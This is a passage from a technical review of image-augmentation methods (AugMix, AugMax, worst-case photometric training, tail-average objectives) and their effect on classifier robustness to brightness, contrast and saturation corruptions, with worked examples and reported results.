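| Weighted average x_aug | (0.15, 0.12, 0.06) | (0.35, 0.48, 0.30) | (0.60, 0.58, 0.54) |
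| Blend x_mix | (0.17, 0.11, 0.08) | (0.41, 0.45, 0.26) | (0.68, 0.63, 0.56) |

The middle pixel had more red than green and now has slightly more green than red. The red values ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and now range from 0.17 to 0.68, mainly because the shifted copies place dark pixels over light ones. Averaging misaligned copies thus tends to lower contrast, even though AugMix has no operation for lowering it.

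### Which tone operations AugMix kept

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment's list. To keep these separate from the ImageNet-C corruptions, they removed contrast, colour (saturation), brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square of the picture, and added no noise or blur. In the torchvision code, the remaining operations are rotation, horizontal and vertical shears, horizontal and vertical shifts, and four tone operations. Two of the tone operations, autocontrast and solarise, appear in the example above. Of the other two, posterise keeps only the first few bits of each value, leaving fewer distinct levels, and equalise spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1.

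If AugMix draws each of its nine operations with equal probability, about 96 per cent of mixed pictures contain at least one of the four tone changes. However, none of the four multiplies the whole picture by a chosen brightness or contrast factor. Autocontrast and equalise have no strength setting, and autocontrast does nothing to a photograph whose channels already run from 0 to 1. Equalise tends to lighten dark photographs and darken light ones, which moves them towards a medium exposure, whereas jitter can make a dark picture even darker. The published AugMix is therefore not a photometric augmentation in the way that jitter is, although it does lower the brightness and contrast errors on ImageNet-C.

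Library versions of AugMix may differ from the published one, which leaves out brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations. Torchvision's version has an *all_ops* switch that adds them, and PyTorch's documentation lists the switch as on by default. MosaicML's version also includes all four. A model trained "with AugMix" may therefore have seen direct brightness and contrast changes.

With torchvision's defaults, AugMix's brightness changes are small. At the default severity of 3, the possible brightness factors are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. A chain that multiplies brightness by 1.2 gets a sixth of the weight on average, so it lightens the blended picture by about 3 per cent. By comparison, colour jitter at strength 0.4 changes brightness by 20 per cent on average.

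### What the consistency loss adds

Torchvision's AugMix produces only the mixed picture, but the published method also changes the training loss. The program makes two mixed copies of each picture and runs the classifier on the original and both copies. Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the three lists of class probabilities, and M for their average. The loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂), with JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)].

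KL(p‖M) is the sum of p · ln(p/M) over all classes, which is 0 when p equals M and grows as they differ more. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions differ. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which tests the loss on other kinds of network, gives λ = 12 as AugMix's value.

Suppose there are two classes, dog and wolf, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on each of the two augmented copies. The average is 0.7. The KL terms are 0.116 for the original and 0.023 for each copy, so JS is 0.054. Multiplied by 12, the penalty is 0.65, about six times the label loss of 0.105 on the original. The penalty would be 0 if the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.9 on all three versions.

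The consistency loss compares the probabilities the model gives every class on different versions of the same picture. Training with jitter and worst-case training with the plain min-max objective both use one altered version per picture and make no such comparison. If a change to the picture moves 0.4 of the probability from "wolf" to "toaster" and leaves the correct class, "dog", at 0.6, the cross-entropy stays the same but the consistency loss rises.

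AugMix applies the label loss only to the original image. If a model made the same wrong prediction for all three versions of the image, the consistency penalty would be zero, and only the label loss would correct it. That penalty, the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, is bounded, unlike KL divergence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as an upper bound, and because the penalty compares three predictions, it also cannot exceed ln 3, about 1.1.

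The consistency loss does not require AugMix's images, so it could also be added to jitter or to worst-case brightness training. However, the similar penalty in the TRADES objective did not improve robust accuracy in Hsiung and colleagues' worst-case training.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet, a network with extra channels per layer, and reported the average error rate over all corruptions.

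| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain | 17.0% |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, consistency loss | 11.2% |

Random operations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points gained. The consistency loss lowers error by about 2 points with or without mixing. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowers error by 2.8 points without mixing and 3.9 with it. Using the original and one copy worked less well than using two copies, and a third copy added little.

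On ImageNet, full AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9 to 22.4 per cent. MosaicML's *AugMix* reports a clean accuracy gain of about 0.5 points without the consistency loss, compared with 1.5 points in the original paper. The loss therefore seems to improve clean accuracy as well, although these figures come from different training set-ups.

### AugMax: learning the most damaging mixture

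Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) argue in *AugMax* that AugMix images are varied but too easy. They plotted a classifier's internal features for 300 CIFAR-10 training images from three classes. AugMix spread the images out but put few near the class boundaries, while a pixel-wise attack bunched them there. AugMax is meant to produce images that are both varied and difficult.

The program draws operations, strengths and chain lengths at random, exactly as AugMix does. It then looks for the m and w that give the highest loss:

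m*, w* = argmax L(f(x_mix), y), with m between 0 and 1 and the weights w positive and adding up to 1.

The search keeps the weights valid by adjusting three unrestricted numbers p₁, p₂ and p₃ and setting wᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / [exp(p₁) + exp(p₂) + exp(p₃)]. Each step moves m and every pᵢ by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss. On ImageNet the search takes at most five steps, and it stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong.

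Gradient ascent is practical because the blend is a weighted sum. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to a pixel value of the blend, the derivative with respect to wⱼ is (1 − m) times the sum of g · cⱼ over all pixel values. The program computes the chains once and does not differentiate through operations such as posterise, which have no useful derivative.

In the worked example, the search might start from w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and m = 0.4. Suppose the loss rises as weight moves towards chain 2 and away from the original, and the classifier's prediction stays correct. After five steps, w is about (0.33, 0.54, 0.13) and m is 0, so the original no longer contributes directly.

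AugMax's search cannot go much further, because each pᵢ starts between 0 and 1 and moves by at most 0.5, so no chain can get more than 79 per cent of the chain weight. AugMix's random weights exceed that limit for about 14 per cent of pictures. AugMax therefore makes damaging mixtures more common, but on ImageNet it never produces the most lopsided ones.

AugMax's training loss also differs from AugMix's. It averages the label loss on the original and AugMax pictures, then adds the consistency penalty across the original, an ordinary AugMix copy and the AugMax copy.

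### Split normalisation

Wang and colleagues found that AugMax improved an ordinary network only slightly, which they attributed to the wide variety of images it produces. Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of internal features by its mean and variance over a training batch. When a batch mixes clean and strongly altered images, a single mean and variance describe neither kind well.

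Their replacement, DuBIN, splits the channels of each layer into two halves. One half goes through dual batch normalisation, which keeps separate statistics for clean and AugMax pictures. The other half goes through instance normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance within a single picture. The layer then rejoins the halves. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio use the same layers in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* and note that only the clean-picture statistics are used at test time.

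Instance normalisation could matter especially for photometric changes. If a lighting change multiplies a feature channel by a factor and adds a constant, normalising that channel by its mean and variance for the image removes both. This holds only approximately in real networks, but an improvement on brightness or contrast with DuBIN could come partly from its normalisation layers rather than from the adversarial mixing.

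### Overall scores

Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that their method improves accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruptions, over the best earlier methods by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C, 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C, 1.82 on Tiny ImageNet-C and 0.71 on ImageNet-C. Their ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
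|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.83% | 30.91% | 87.47 |
| AugMix | 68.06% | 34.58% | 83.08 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 67.62% | 35.01% | 82.56 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 65.32% | 45.84% | 69.29 |
| DeepAugment + AugMax with DuBIN | 64.43% | 46.55% | 68.47 |

The 0.71-point figure is for both methods combined with DeepAugment, which alters pictures by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly disturbed weights. Without DeepAugment, AugMax beat AugMix by 0.43 points on ImageNet-C but did 0.44 points worse on clean pictures. These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report the spread between repeated runs only for CIFAR.

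The CIFAR runs also show how much of the gain came from the adversarial search and how much from the new layers. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 89.01 per cent for AugMix, 89.74 for AugMix with DuBIN, and 90.67 for AugMax with DuBIN. Adversarial mixing therefore accounted for 0.93 points of the 1.66-point gain, and on CIFAR-100-C it accounted for 1.33 of 1.79. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.6 points.

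A longer search didn't help much. Going from five to ten steps raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.49 to 90.67 per cent, while letting the search continue until the classifier had made three mistakes instead of the usual one lowered it to 90.21. Reducing the weight of the consistency loss, λ, from 10 to 1 had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 88.89.

Estimates of how much extra computation AugMax needs vary. Wang and colleagues measured 2,669 seconds per pass through ImageNet for standard training, 3,622 for AugMix and 5,264 for AugMax, so AugMax took about twice as long as standard training. Vaish and colleagues count about eight times as many arithmetic operations for AugMax as for standard training, and three times as many for AugMix. Stopping AugMax's search early saves some of those operations, and the time all methods spend loading and altering images probably makes their measured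 training times closer.

Vaish and colleagues also question whether the search is necessary. They add randomly chosen wave patterns to each colour channel and use the same split layers, but do no search. With AugMix as the main augmentation, their method beat AugMax by 1.6 points in clean accuracy on ImageNet and 4.1 points on ImageNet-C. But wave patterns are a new kind of image change, so the result doesn't show how AugMax compares with random mixing of the same operations.

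Wang and colleagues also tested AdvMix, which searches over the strengths of the operations instead of the mixture, and so is closer to worst-case brightness training. It picks the strengths, such as rotation angles and shift distances, by worst-of-k with k = 5 and mixes the chains at random. On CIFAR-100-C with a ResNet-18, AdvMix reached 56.89 per cent accuracy, against 62.67 for AugMix and 64.02 for AugMax with DuBIN. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 78.23 per cent with AugMix to 72.36 with AdvMix. The two drops are almost the same size, so the strength search seems to have made the classifier worse in general. AdvMix did not search over brightness or contrast factors, because AugMix's list of operations leaves them out.

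## Whether the worst setting teaches more than a random one

Searching for the most damaging brightness, contrast or gamma setting makes training roughly 5 to 20 times more expensive than random jitter, so the search has to teach the model something that random draws don't. The case for it rests on three premises:

- Random draws waste effort, because many of them land on mild settings that the model already handles.
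- Hard settings carry the signal, so a picture with a high loss improves the model more than a picture with a low one.
- The gain carries over, so a model that copes with the most damaging setting also does better on average, over settings that nobody chose to hurt it.

Cross-entropy supports the idea that a model learns more from hard settings. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model gives that class. For the dog picture in the first section, p was 0.9 before darkening and 0.6 after it, so the derivative is four times as large for the dark version. But random augmentation uses the same loss, so its updates also grow when it happens to draw a damaging setting.

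Random augmentation wastes more draws when the damaging settings are rarer. If they fill the top tenth of one parameter's range, as in the earlier worst-of-k example, 100 passes through the training set give each picture about ten damaging settings with random augmentation and about 65 with worst-of-10. Both are plenty, and 65 may not teach more than ten. If the damage requires brightness, contrast and gamma all to be in the top tenth, the same 100 passes produce such a combination for only about 10 per cent of pictures with random augmentation, compared with about 63 per cent with worst-of-10.

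### Random draws against a worst-case test

The experiment closest to this question is by Sehwag and colleagues, who sorted their 24 image changes into geometric, noise, blur, photometric and weather groups. The photometric group contains brightness and gamma contrast. They measured robust accuracy with a worst-of-50 attack on each test picture.

One study trained two ResNet-18s on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at the usual image size, one with a single random setting per image (k = 1) and the other with the worst of ten. After 100 epochs, the two had similar clean and robust accuracy, and the random version had needed about a sixth of the computation. The proposed explanation is that these image changes have few parameters, so a network can generalise from a weak search. The evidence is a single plot that doesn't show variation between runs. The image change used is not named, so it may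 not have been photometric.

Sehwag and colleagues used k = 1 in all their other experiments, so their photometric results show how much random training alone improves worst-case accuracy. Training on brightness or gamma raised robust accuracy against the same change by an average of 26.8 points on ImageNet and 61.0 points on the ten-class subset.

The accuracies before training need a correction. The text gives the photometric baseline as 18.6 per cent for ImageNet and 33.7 per cent for the ten-class subset, but the two sets of figures seem to have swapped labels. The paper also gives averages over all 24 changes: 21.4 per cent for ImageNet and 33.2 per cent for the subset. The five groups have 8, 6, 5, 2 and 3 members, and weighting the figures labelled as the ten-class subset by those sizes gives

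(8 · 21.0 + 6 · 14.6 + 5 · 28.8 + 2 · 33.7 + 3 · 15.7) / 24 = 21.4,

which is ImageNet's average. The figures labelled as ImageNet give 33.8, close to the subset's 33.2. With the labels exchanged, the photometric results are these:

| Network and data | Robust accuracy without augmentation | Gain from random training | Robust accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 33.7% | 26.8 points | 60.5% |
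| ResNet-18, ten classes | 18.6% | 61.0 points | 79.6% |

The ImageNet network had 68.4 per cent accuracy on clean pictures. Photometric attacks lowered this by 34.7 points, and random training recovered 26.8 of them. If clean accuracy stayed at 68.4 per cent, even a perfect search for the worst setting could add only about 8 points more. However, Sehwag and colleagues trained the baseline without any augmentation, not even cropping, which makes random training look good.

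They also tested whether training on one image change protects against others. Each cell in the table below gives the difference in robust accuracy in percentage points, first for ImageNet and then for the ten-class subset. Cells where the row and column match exclude the image change used in training, so the photometric cell covers training on brightness and attacking with gamma, and the reverse.

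| Trained on | Geometric attack | Noise attack | Blur attack | Photometric attack | Weather attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 10 / 21 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 12 | −2 / 7 | 0 / 3 |
| Noise | 0 / 5 | 6 / 8 | 3 / 10 | −4 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Blur | −1 / 0 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 17 | −6 / −2 | 0 / 4 |
| Photometric | 0 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −2 | 20 / 56 | 0 / 2 |
| Weather | −2 / −4 | 2 / 0 | −1 / 1 | −3 / −1 | 9 / 12 |

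Training on brightness protects against gamma attacks, and training on gamma protects against brightness attacks, far better than training transfers within any other group. On ImageNet this transfer adds 20 points, about three quarters of the gain from training on the attacked change itself. Photometric training gives almost no protection against changes outside the group, and on ImageNet the other four kinds of training slightly weaken the network against photometric attacks. The transfer came from training on random settings, so a model can become more robust to a change without training on its worst setting, or even on that exact change.

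### When damaging settings are rare

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, studied a case where search should help more. They chained several operations, such as changing brightness, contrast, saturation or sharpness, or strengthening the red, green or blue channel separately. Counting each strength as its own option gave them 211 options and 9.4 million possible chains of three. Their plot of 10,000 random chains on an ordinary digit classifier shows that many do little harm and a few do severe harm.

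They compared random chains with two methods that search during training. Both searches start with a list that contains only the unaltered picture and repeat three steps:

1. Train for a while, altering each picture with a chain drawn at random from the list.
2. Try about 100 new chains on a sample of training pictures and find the chain that lowers the current model's accuracy most.
3. Add that chain to the list.

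One method tries random chains in the second step, and the other uses an evolutionary search that recombines and mutates the most damaging chains found so far. After 100 searches, the list has 101 entries.

The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on MNIST handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on CamVid street scenes, where the task is to label every pixel. The attack rows show accuracy under the most damaging chain that an evolutionary search finds for the trained model.

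| Training data and test | Standard | Random chains | Random search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| MNIST, attack | 12.2 | 92.7 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, tested on house numbers (SVHN) | 36.5 | 39.5 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| MNIST, tested on digits over coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 59.0 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
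| CIFAR-10, attack | 56.5 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL-10 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 52.6 | 53.4 |
| CamVid, clean | 86.2 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| CamVid, attack | 31.1 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.2 |

Random chains provide most of the protection against the attack. They account for about 30 of the 35 points that evolutionary search gains on CIFAR-10, and for nearly all of the gain on CamVid. The searched chains matter more on data from other sources. On house numbers, random chains add 3 points to the standard model and evolutionary search adds 12. The 9-point gap is larger than the spread between runs, though that spread is also large (a standard deviation of 5.2 points for evolutionary search). On STL-10, which has nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10 but different photographs, evolutionary search adds about 3 points more than random chains.

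This is the best evidence in favour of searching, but it doesn't show that the setting must fit the individual picture. Volpi and Murino choose each chain for its effect on a whole sample of pictures, then apply it to any picture. Their method amounts to random augmentation from a short list of hard settings, which is closer to jitter skewed towards strong settings than to a search per picture and needs far less computation. The searched versions also have less variety, since they repeat at most 101 chains while random augmentation draws from millions.

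On CIFAR-10, Hsiung and colleagues report a much larger advantage for searching for the worst setting. To test whether their search mattered, they altered the training pictures in advance with random hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast settings, then ran ordinary pixel-wise adversarial training on them. The table compares the resulting model with one trained by their full method, generalised adversarial training (GAT), and one given only pixel-wise training. All three are Wide ResNets, and the attack combines all five changes.

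| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack, random order of changes | Attack, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise only | 84.9% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Pixel-wise, on pictures altered at random in advance | 85.4% | 54.6% | 47.5% |
| GAT, searched settings | 83.4% | 71.6% | 67.8% |

Searching for the worst setting seems to add about 17 to 20 points, although random alterations already deliver about two thirds of the total gain. The comparison is unfair to random augmentation, however, because Hsiung and colleagues generated the altered pictures once and reused them at every pass. Ordinary jitter draws a new setting each time, so over their 150 passes it would show 150 variants of each picture. Part of the 20 points may therefore come from GAT's fresh pictures rather than from the search. A fair test would draw new random settings from the same intervals at every pass.

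The starting weights also matter. The middle row comes from a network that already had pixel-wise training. When Hsiung and colleagues started from an ordinary network and trained on the same pictures, accuracy under the learned-order attack was 28.5 per cent, 19 points lower. That is almost as large as the difference the search appears to make.

### Whether the hardest pictures teach the most

The most damaging setting can leave a model nothing to learn from. Adding 1 to every pixel value turns any photograph white. A model can do no better than guess the class of a white picture, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for 1,000 equally common classes. If the training range included this setting, worst-case training would choose it for nearly every picture that the model can otherwise recognise, and the model would learn almost nothing. Random jitter over the same range would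 produce some nearly white pictures, but also many useful ones. Worst-case training therefore depends much more on choosing the range well than random jitter does.

Less extreme settings can also be too hard. According to *AROID* (2023), which learns an augmentation policy for pixel-wise adversarial training, harder images reduce overfitting, but images too hard for the model to fit also lower accuracy and even robustness. The best difficulty depends on the model and the training set-up, but worst-case training always uses the hardest setting in the range.

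Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that random augmentation falls short of methods that use a loss to choose their changes because its greater variety makes successive updates work against each other. They demonstrate this on MNIST by training a model on digits rotated by 45 degrees and then retraining it on digits at another angle. The model keeps 98.5 per cent accuracy on the first set when the second angle differs by 10 degrees, but only 25.2 per cent when it differs by 90 degrees.

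Their remedy, which involves no search, periodically compares the current weights with a copy saved some steps earlier and averages each of the 80 per cent that changed most with its saved value. The results below are accuracies on kinds of image absent from training. PACS tests on art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the digits test uses four other digit collections.

| Training | PACS | Digits |
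|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| ADA, adversarially chosen changes | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| PDEN, learned changes | 56.1% | 74.8% |
| RandAugment, random changes | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 58.4% | 78.9% |

With weight averaging, random changes beat both methods that learn or search for their changes. Without it, they are still 17 points better than ADA on digits, though slightly worse on PACS. Random augmentation may therefore fall short more because of how the model absorbs its updates than because the settings are easy. But the comparison applies weight averaging only to random changes, and it might help searched ones too. The retraining experiment also exaggerates the conflict for photometric jitter, since a jittered batch mixes lighter and darker pictures and the model never trains for long on only one kind.

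*ActiveAugment* (2026) chooses augmentations during training using rules from active learning, the study of which examples are most worth labelling. The selected augmentations match or beat random ones, but their advantage shrinks as the amount of labelled data grows and is smaller on image changes absent from training. On MNIST and STL-10, augmentation didn't help. ImageNet has far more labelled pictures than most data sets, so the shrinking advantage gives little reason to expect a large gain from selection there.

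### The price in clean accuracy

Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet results show that a more robust model is not always more accurate. Each attack column gives a ResNet-50's accuracy when gradient ascent picks the most damaging setting for each test image. The attacks use the same intervals as GAT's training, and saturation has the same range of factors as contrast.

| Training | Clean | Brightness attack | Contrast attack | Saturation attack | Five changes combined, learned order | Pixel-wise attack |
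|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Pixel-wise only | 62.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 9.0% | 33.5% |
| GAT | 60.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 25.2% |

Under the brightness attack, the standard model loses 6.9 points and GAT loses 2.3, so by that measure GAT is three times as robust. But the standard model still gets 69.2 per cent of the attacked pictures right, compared with 57.7 per cent for GAT, so it is the better choice for accuracy even when an attacker controls the brightness. In absolute terms, GAT is clearly ahead only against the pixel-wise attack and combinations of changes. The combined attack in the table can also shift hue anywhere on the colour wheel.

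Most of GAT's clean-accuracy loss probably comes from pixel-wise adversarial training rather than brightness training. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned GAT from a network that already had pixel-wise training, and they kept the pixel-wise attack during fine-tuning. A model with pixel-wise training alone has 62.4 per cent clean accuracy, 13.7 points below the standard model, while GAT is 16.1 points below it. Pixel-wise training also increased the drop in accuracy under the brightness attack from 6.9 points to 8.8. Adding the other attacks reduced that drop to 2.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by another 2.4.

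That subtraction gives only a rough estimate of the clean accuracy lost to the photometric attacks, because GAT's other attacks include hue and rotation as well as brightness, contrast and saturation. Hsiung and colleagues didn't train any model against photometric changes alone. Starting from an ordinary network might have preserved much more clean accuracy, but they found training from scratch unstable, and on CIFAR-10 it mostly gave lower clean accuracy than fine-tuning.

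In their results on house numbers, worst-case training lowers clean accuracy by less. The standard model has 95.4 per cent clean accuracy and 92.2 per cent under the brightness attack, while the better of the two GAT models has 93.6 and 92.5. Worst-case training is practically level with ordinary training on attacked pictures and about 2 points behind on clean ones.

In Sehwag and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, random augmentation raised clean accuracy from 68.4 to 71.8 per cent and average robust accuracy from 21.4 to 50.0 per cent. Each training picture received one of 24 changes, chosen at random and applied at a random setting. Some of the gain in clean accuracy must come from using any augmentation at all, and 71.8 per cent is still below the 76.1 per cent of Hsiung and colleagues' standard ResNet-50. On the ten-class subset, adding a weak pixel-wise attack to this training lowered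 robustness to the 24 changes by only 1 to 5 points.

In Volpi and Murino's experiments, random and searched chains gave almost the same clean accuracy. All three augmented models lost about 1 point on CamVid, and none lost more than 0.2 on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This suggests that choosing harder settings doesn't by itself harm clean accuracy, at least when the training list also contains the unaltered picture and many older chains. However, AdvMix, the worst-of-5 strength search that Wang and colleagues tried in their work on AugMax, was almost 6 points less accurate than AugMix on clean CIFAR-100 pictures. AdvMix searches afresh for every picture and keeps only the worst candidate.

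### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Several training objectives lie between the average loss over the range and the maximum loss. They differ in how much weight they give to the damaging settings. For example, if five equally likely brightness settings on one picture give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5, the average is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.5.

| Objective | What training minimises | Value here |
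|---|---|---|
| Average | mean loss | 0.50 |
| Quantile, ρ = 0.3 | lowest level that at most 30% of settings exceed | 0.60 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | square root of the mean squared loss | 0.73 |
| Worst-of-2 | expected larger loss of two random draws | 0.76 |
| Tilted loss, t = 2 | ln(mean of e^(t · loss)) / t | 0.85 |
| Tail average, ρ = 0.3 | mean loss over the worst 30% of settings | 1.20 |
| Worst-of-10 | expected largest loss of ten random draws | 1.40 |
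| Worst case | maximum loss | 1.50 |

Worst-of-k training falls between training on the average loss and training on the maximum loss, and a larger k moves it toward the maximum. It is much nearer to the average with two draws and close to the maximum with ten. Finding no benefit at k = 10 therefore does not rule out a benefit at k = 2 or 3, which also takes less compute.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, prefer the quantile because its parameter ρ is the share of changes on which the model is allowed to be wrong, whereas nobody can tell from q or t how robust the finished model will be. They add that the power mean is hard to compute during training and that large values of t make the tilted loss unstable. The quantile is also awkward to optimise, so they train on the tail average, which is never lower than the quantile. For each picture, they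 draw a batch of random changes, find a threshold that about a share ρ of the losses exceed, and update the weights using only the changes whose losses exceed it.

The test on CIFAR-10 changed each pixel value separately, by at most 8/255. The random-change column averages accuracy over 100 random draws per picture. The next column counts a picture as correct only if the model is right on at least 99 per cent of the draws.

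| Training | Clean | Random changes | Right on 99% of changes | Pixel-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Average over random changes | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Worst case | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Tail average | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Tail-average training, which emphasises hard draws rather than only the hardest one, gives the best accuracy on random changes, 2.6 points above training on the average and 9.6 above worst-case training. However, it leaves the model defenceless against a real attacker. Worst-case training is the most robust against the attack but the least accurate on random changes, so in this experiment its worst-case gain doesn't carry over to average accuracy.

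These results may not extend to photometric changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and the worst combination of 3,072 small changes is so rare that random draws essentially never find it. Robey and colleagues prove, for a simple two-class problem, that the accuracy lost by tolerating all but a share ρ of the changes shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values that can change, while the accuracy lost by tolerating every change doesn't shrink. For d = 3,072, 1/√d is about 0.02, but for brightness, contrast and gamma together it is 0.58, so the theorem implies little benefit there. With brightness alone, random jitter reaches the worst 1 per cent of the range about once in a hundred draws.

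The method would still be easy to try on brightness. A program could draw ten settings, run the network on all of them and train on the three with the highest losses. Counting network passes as in the earlier table, this takes about 6.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, compared with 5.5 times for worst-of-10. Robey and colleagues tested only pixel-wise changes and left more general changes in the data to future work.

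## Whether the training range contains the test corruptions

Every method described so far picks its settings from within a training range. If the contrast factors in training run from 0.7 to 1.3, even a thorough search never cuts a picture's contrast to a tenth of its original value. Extending the range might therefore raise accuracy on ImageNet-C more than replacing random draws with a search.

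A training range covers a test corruption if some setting in it produces nearly the same image, however often training uses that setting. Worst-of-k and gradient ascent change only how often training uses each setting, so they cannot make up for a range that leaves the corruption out.

### Training ranges beside ImageNet-C's severities

Training ranges differ widely, and some jitter is very mild. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) uses jitter factors from 0.9 to 1.1, though it applies them to test images rather than in training.

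The table shows which of ImageNet-C's five severities three of the earlier ranges reach.

| Training range | Brightness | Contrast | Saturate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiung and colleagues (brightness ±0.2, contrast and saturation 0.7 to 1.3) | 1 and 2, exact only for greys | none | none |
| Colour jitter, strength 0.4 (factors 0.6 to 1.4) | up to about 2, in combination with contrast | none | none |
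| TrivialAugment (factors 0.01 to 1.99) | none | all five | 1 to 3, with a different formula |

The brightness corruption adds 0.1 to 0.5 to V, the value channel in HSV, so a training limit of 0.2 covers only severities 1 and 2. The training shift matches the corruption exactly only for greys, because Hsiung and colleagues add their shift to red, green and blue instead of V.

The training also applies several changes in a row, which widens the range for some pixels. A shift of 0.2 followed by a factor of 1.3 turns x into 1.3x + 0.26. This raises a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.91, about as much as severity 4 does, but raises black only to 0.26, less than severity 3 does. No setting brightens the whole picture as much as the higher severities do.

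Torchvision's brightness factor alone cannot imitate the corruption, because it leaves black pixels black and the corruption turns them grey. Combining it with the contrast factor makes this possible. For a pixel value x, a brightness factor a, a contrast factor c and a mean grey level m, the result without clipping is a · (c · x + (1 − c) · m). If a · c = 1, this equals x + (a − 1) · m, which adds the same amount to every pixel. With a = 1.4, c = 0.71 and m = 0.5, that amount is 0.2, the same as severity 2 for grey pixels. Colour jitter therefore reaches about as far as Hsiung and colleagues' range on an image of medium brightness, but only when both factors are near these values.

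Contrast is the clearest gap. Hsiung and colleagues train with contrast factors no lower than 0.7, while the mildest contrast corruption in ImageNet-C uses 0.4. Their operation multiplies pixel values by the factor, which also darkens the image, but a brightness shift can correct this. Multiplying by 0.7 and then adding 0.3m reduces contrast around a pixel value m, and 0.3m stays within their brightness limit of 0.2 for any m up to 0.67. The shift leaves the contrast factor at 0.7, so the reduction is still far milder than the mildest test.

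Jitter at strength 0.4 gets closer to the contrast corruption when it lowers brightness and contrast together. Factors of 0.6 for both reduce the differences between pixels to 36 per cent of their original size, compared with 40 per cent at severity 1, but they also darken the picture to 60 per cent of its original brightness. Only about one picture in 300 gets two factors whose product is 0.4 or less. The contrast operation alone would need a jitter strength of 0.6 to reach severity 1 and 0.95 to reach severity 5.

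TrivialAugment covers every contrast severity, although it uses one grey mean instead of a mean per channel. But it applies a contrast factor of 0.4 or less to only about 1.4 per cent of pictures, so each picture gets such a change once or twice on average in 100 passes through the training set. Whether that is enough depends on how much a network learns from rare examples.

### How saturation moves as a side effect

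Training without a saturation operation can still cover a saturation change, because several other photometric changes also alter saturation. The table shows how they affect the pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), which has an HSV saturation of 0.75.

| Change | Pixel afterwards | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.75 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.75 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | (1, 0.6, 0.3), clipped | 0.70 |
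| Add 0.2 | (1, 0.6, 0.4) | 0.60 |
| Subtract 0.2 | (0.6, 0.2, 0) | 1.00 |
| Gamma 2 | (0.64, 0.16, 0.04) | 0.94 |
| Gamma 0.5 | (0.89, 0.63, 0.45) | 0.50 |
| Contrast factor 0.4 around a mean of 0.5 | (0.62, 0.46, 0.38) | 0.39 |

Saturation equals 1 minus the ratio of the smallest channel to the largest. Multiplication leaves that ratio alone unless a channel clips. Gamma raises the ratio to the power γ, so the new saturation is

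S′ = 1 − (1 − S)^γ.

For pale colours, gamma multiplies the saturation S by roughly γ. Gamma 2 raises a saturation of 0.1 to 0.19, nearly the doubling in saturate severity 3, and gamma 0.3 lowers it to 0.03, which matches severity 1. But gamma also changes V (gamma 2 lowers 0.5 to 0.25), while the saturate corruption does not. A model trained on gamma therefore sees vivid colours together with darker tones, which covers the saturate corruption only partly.

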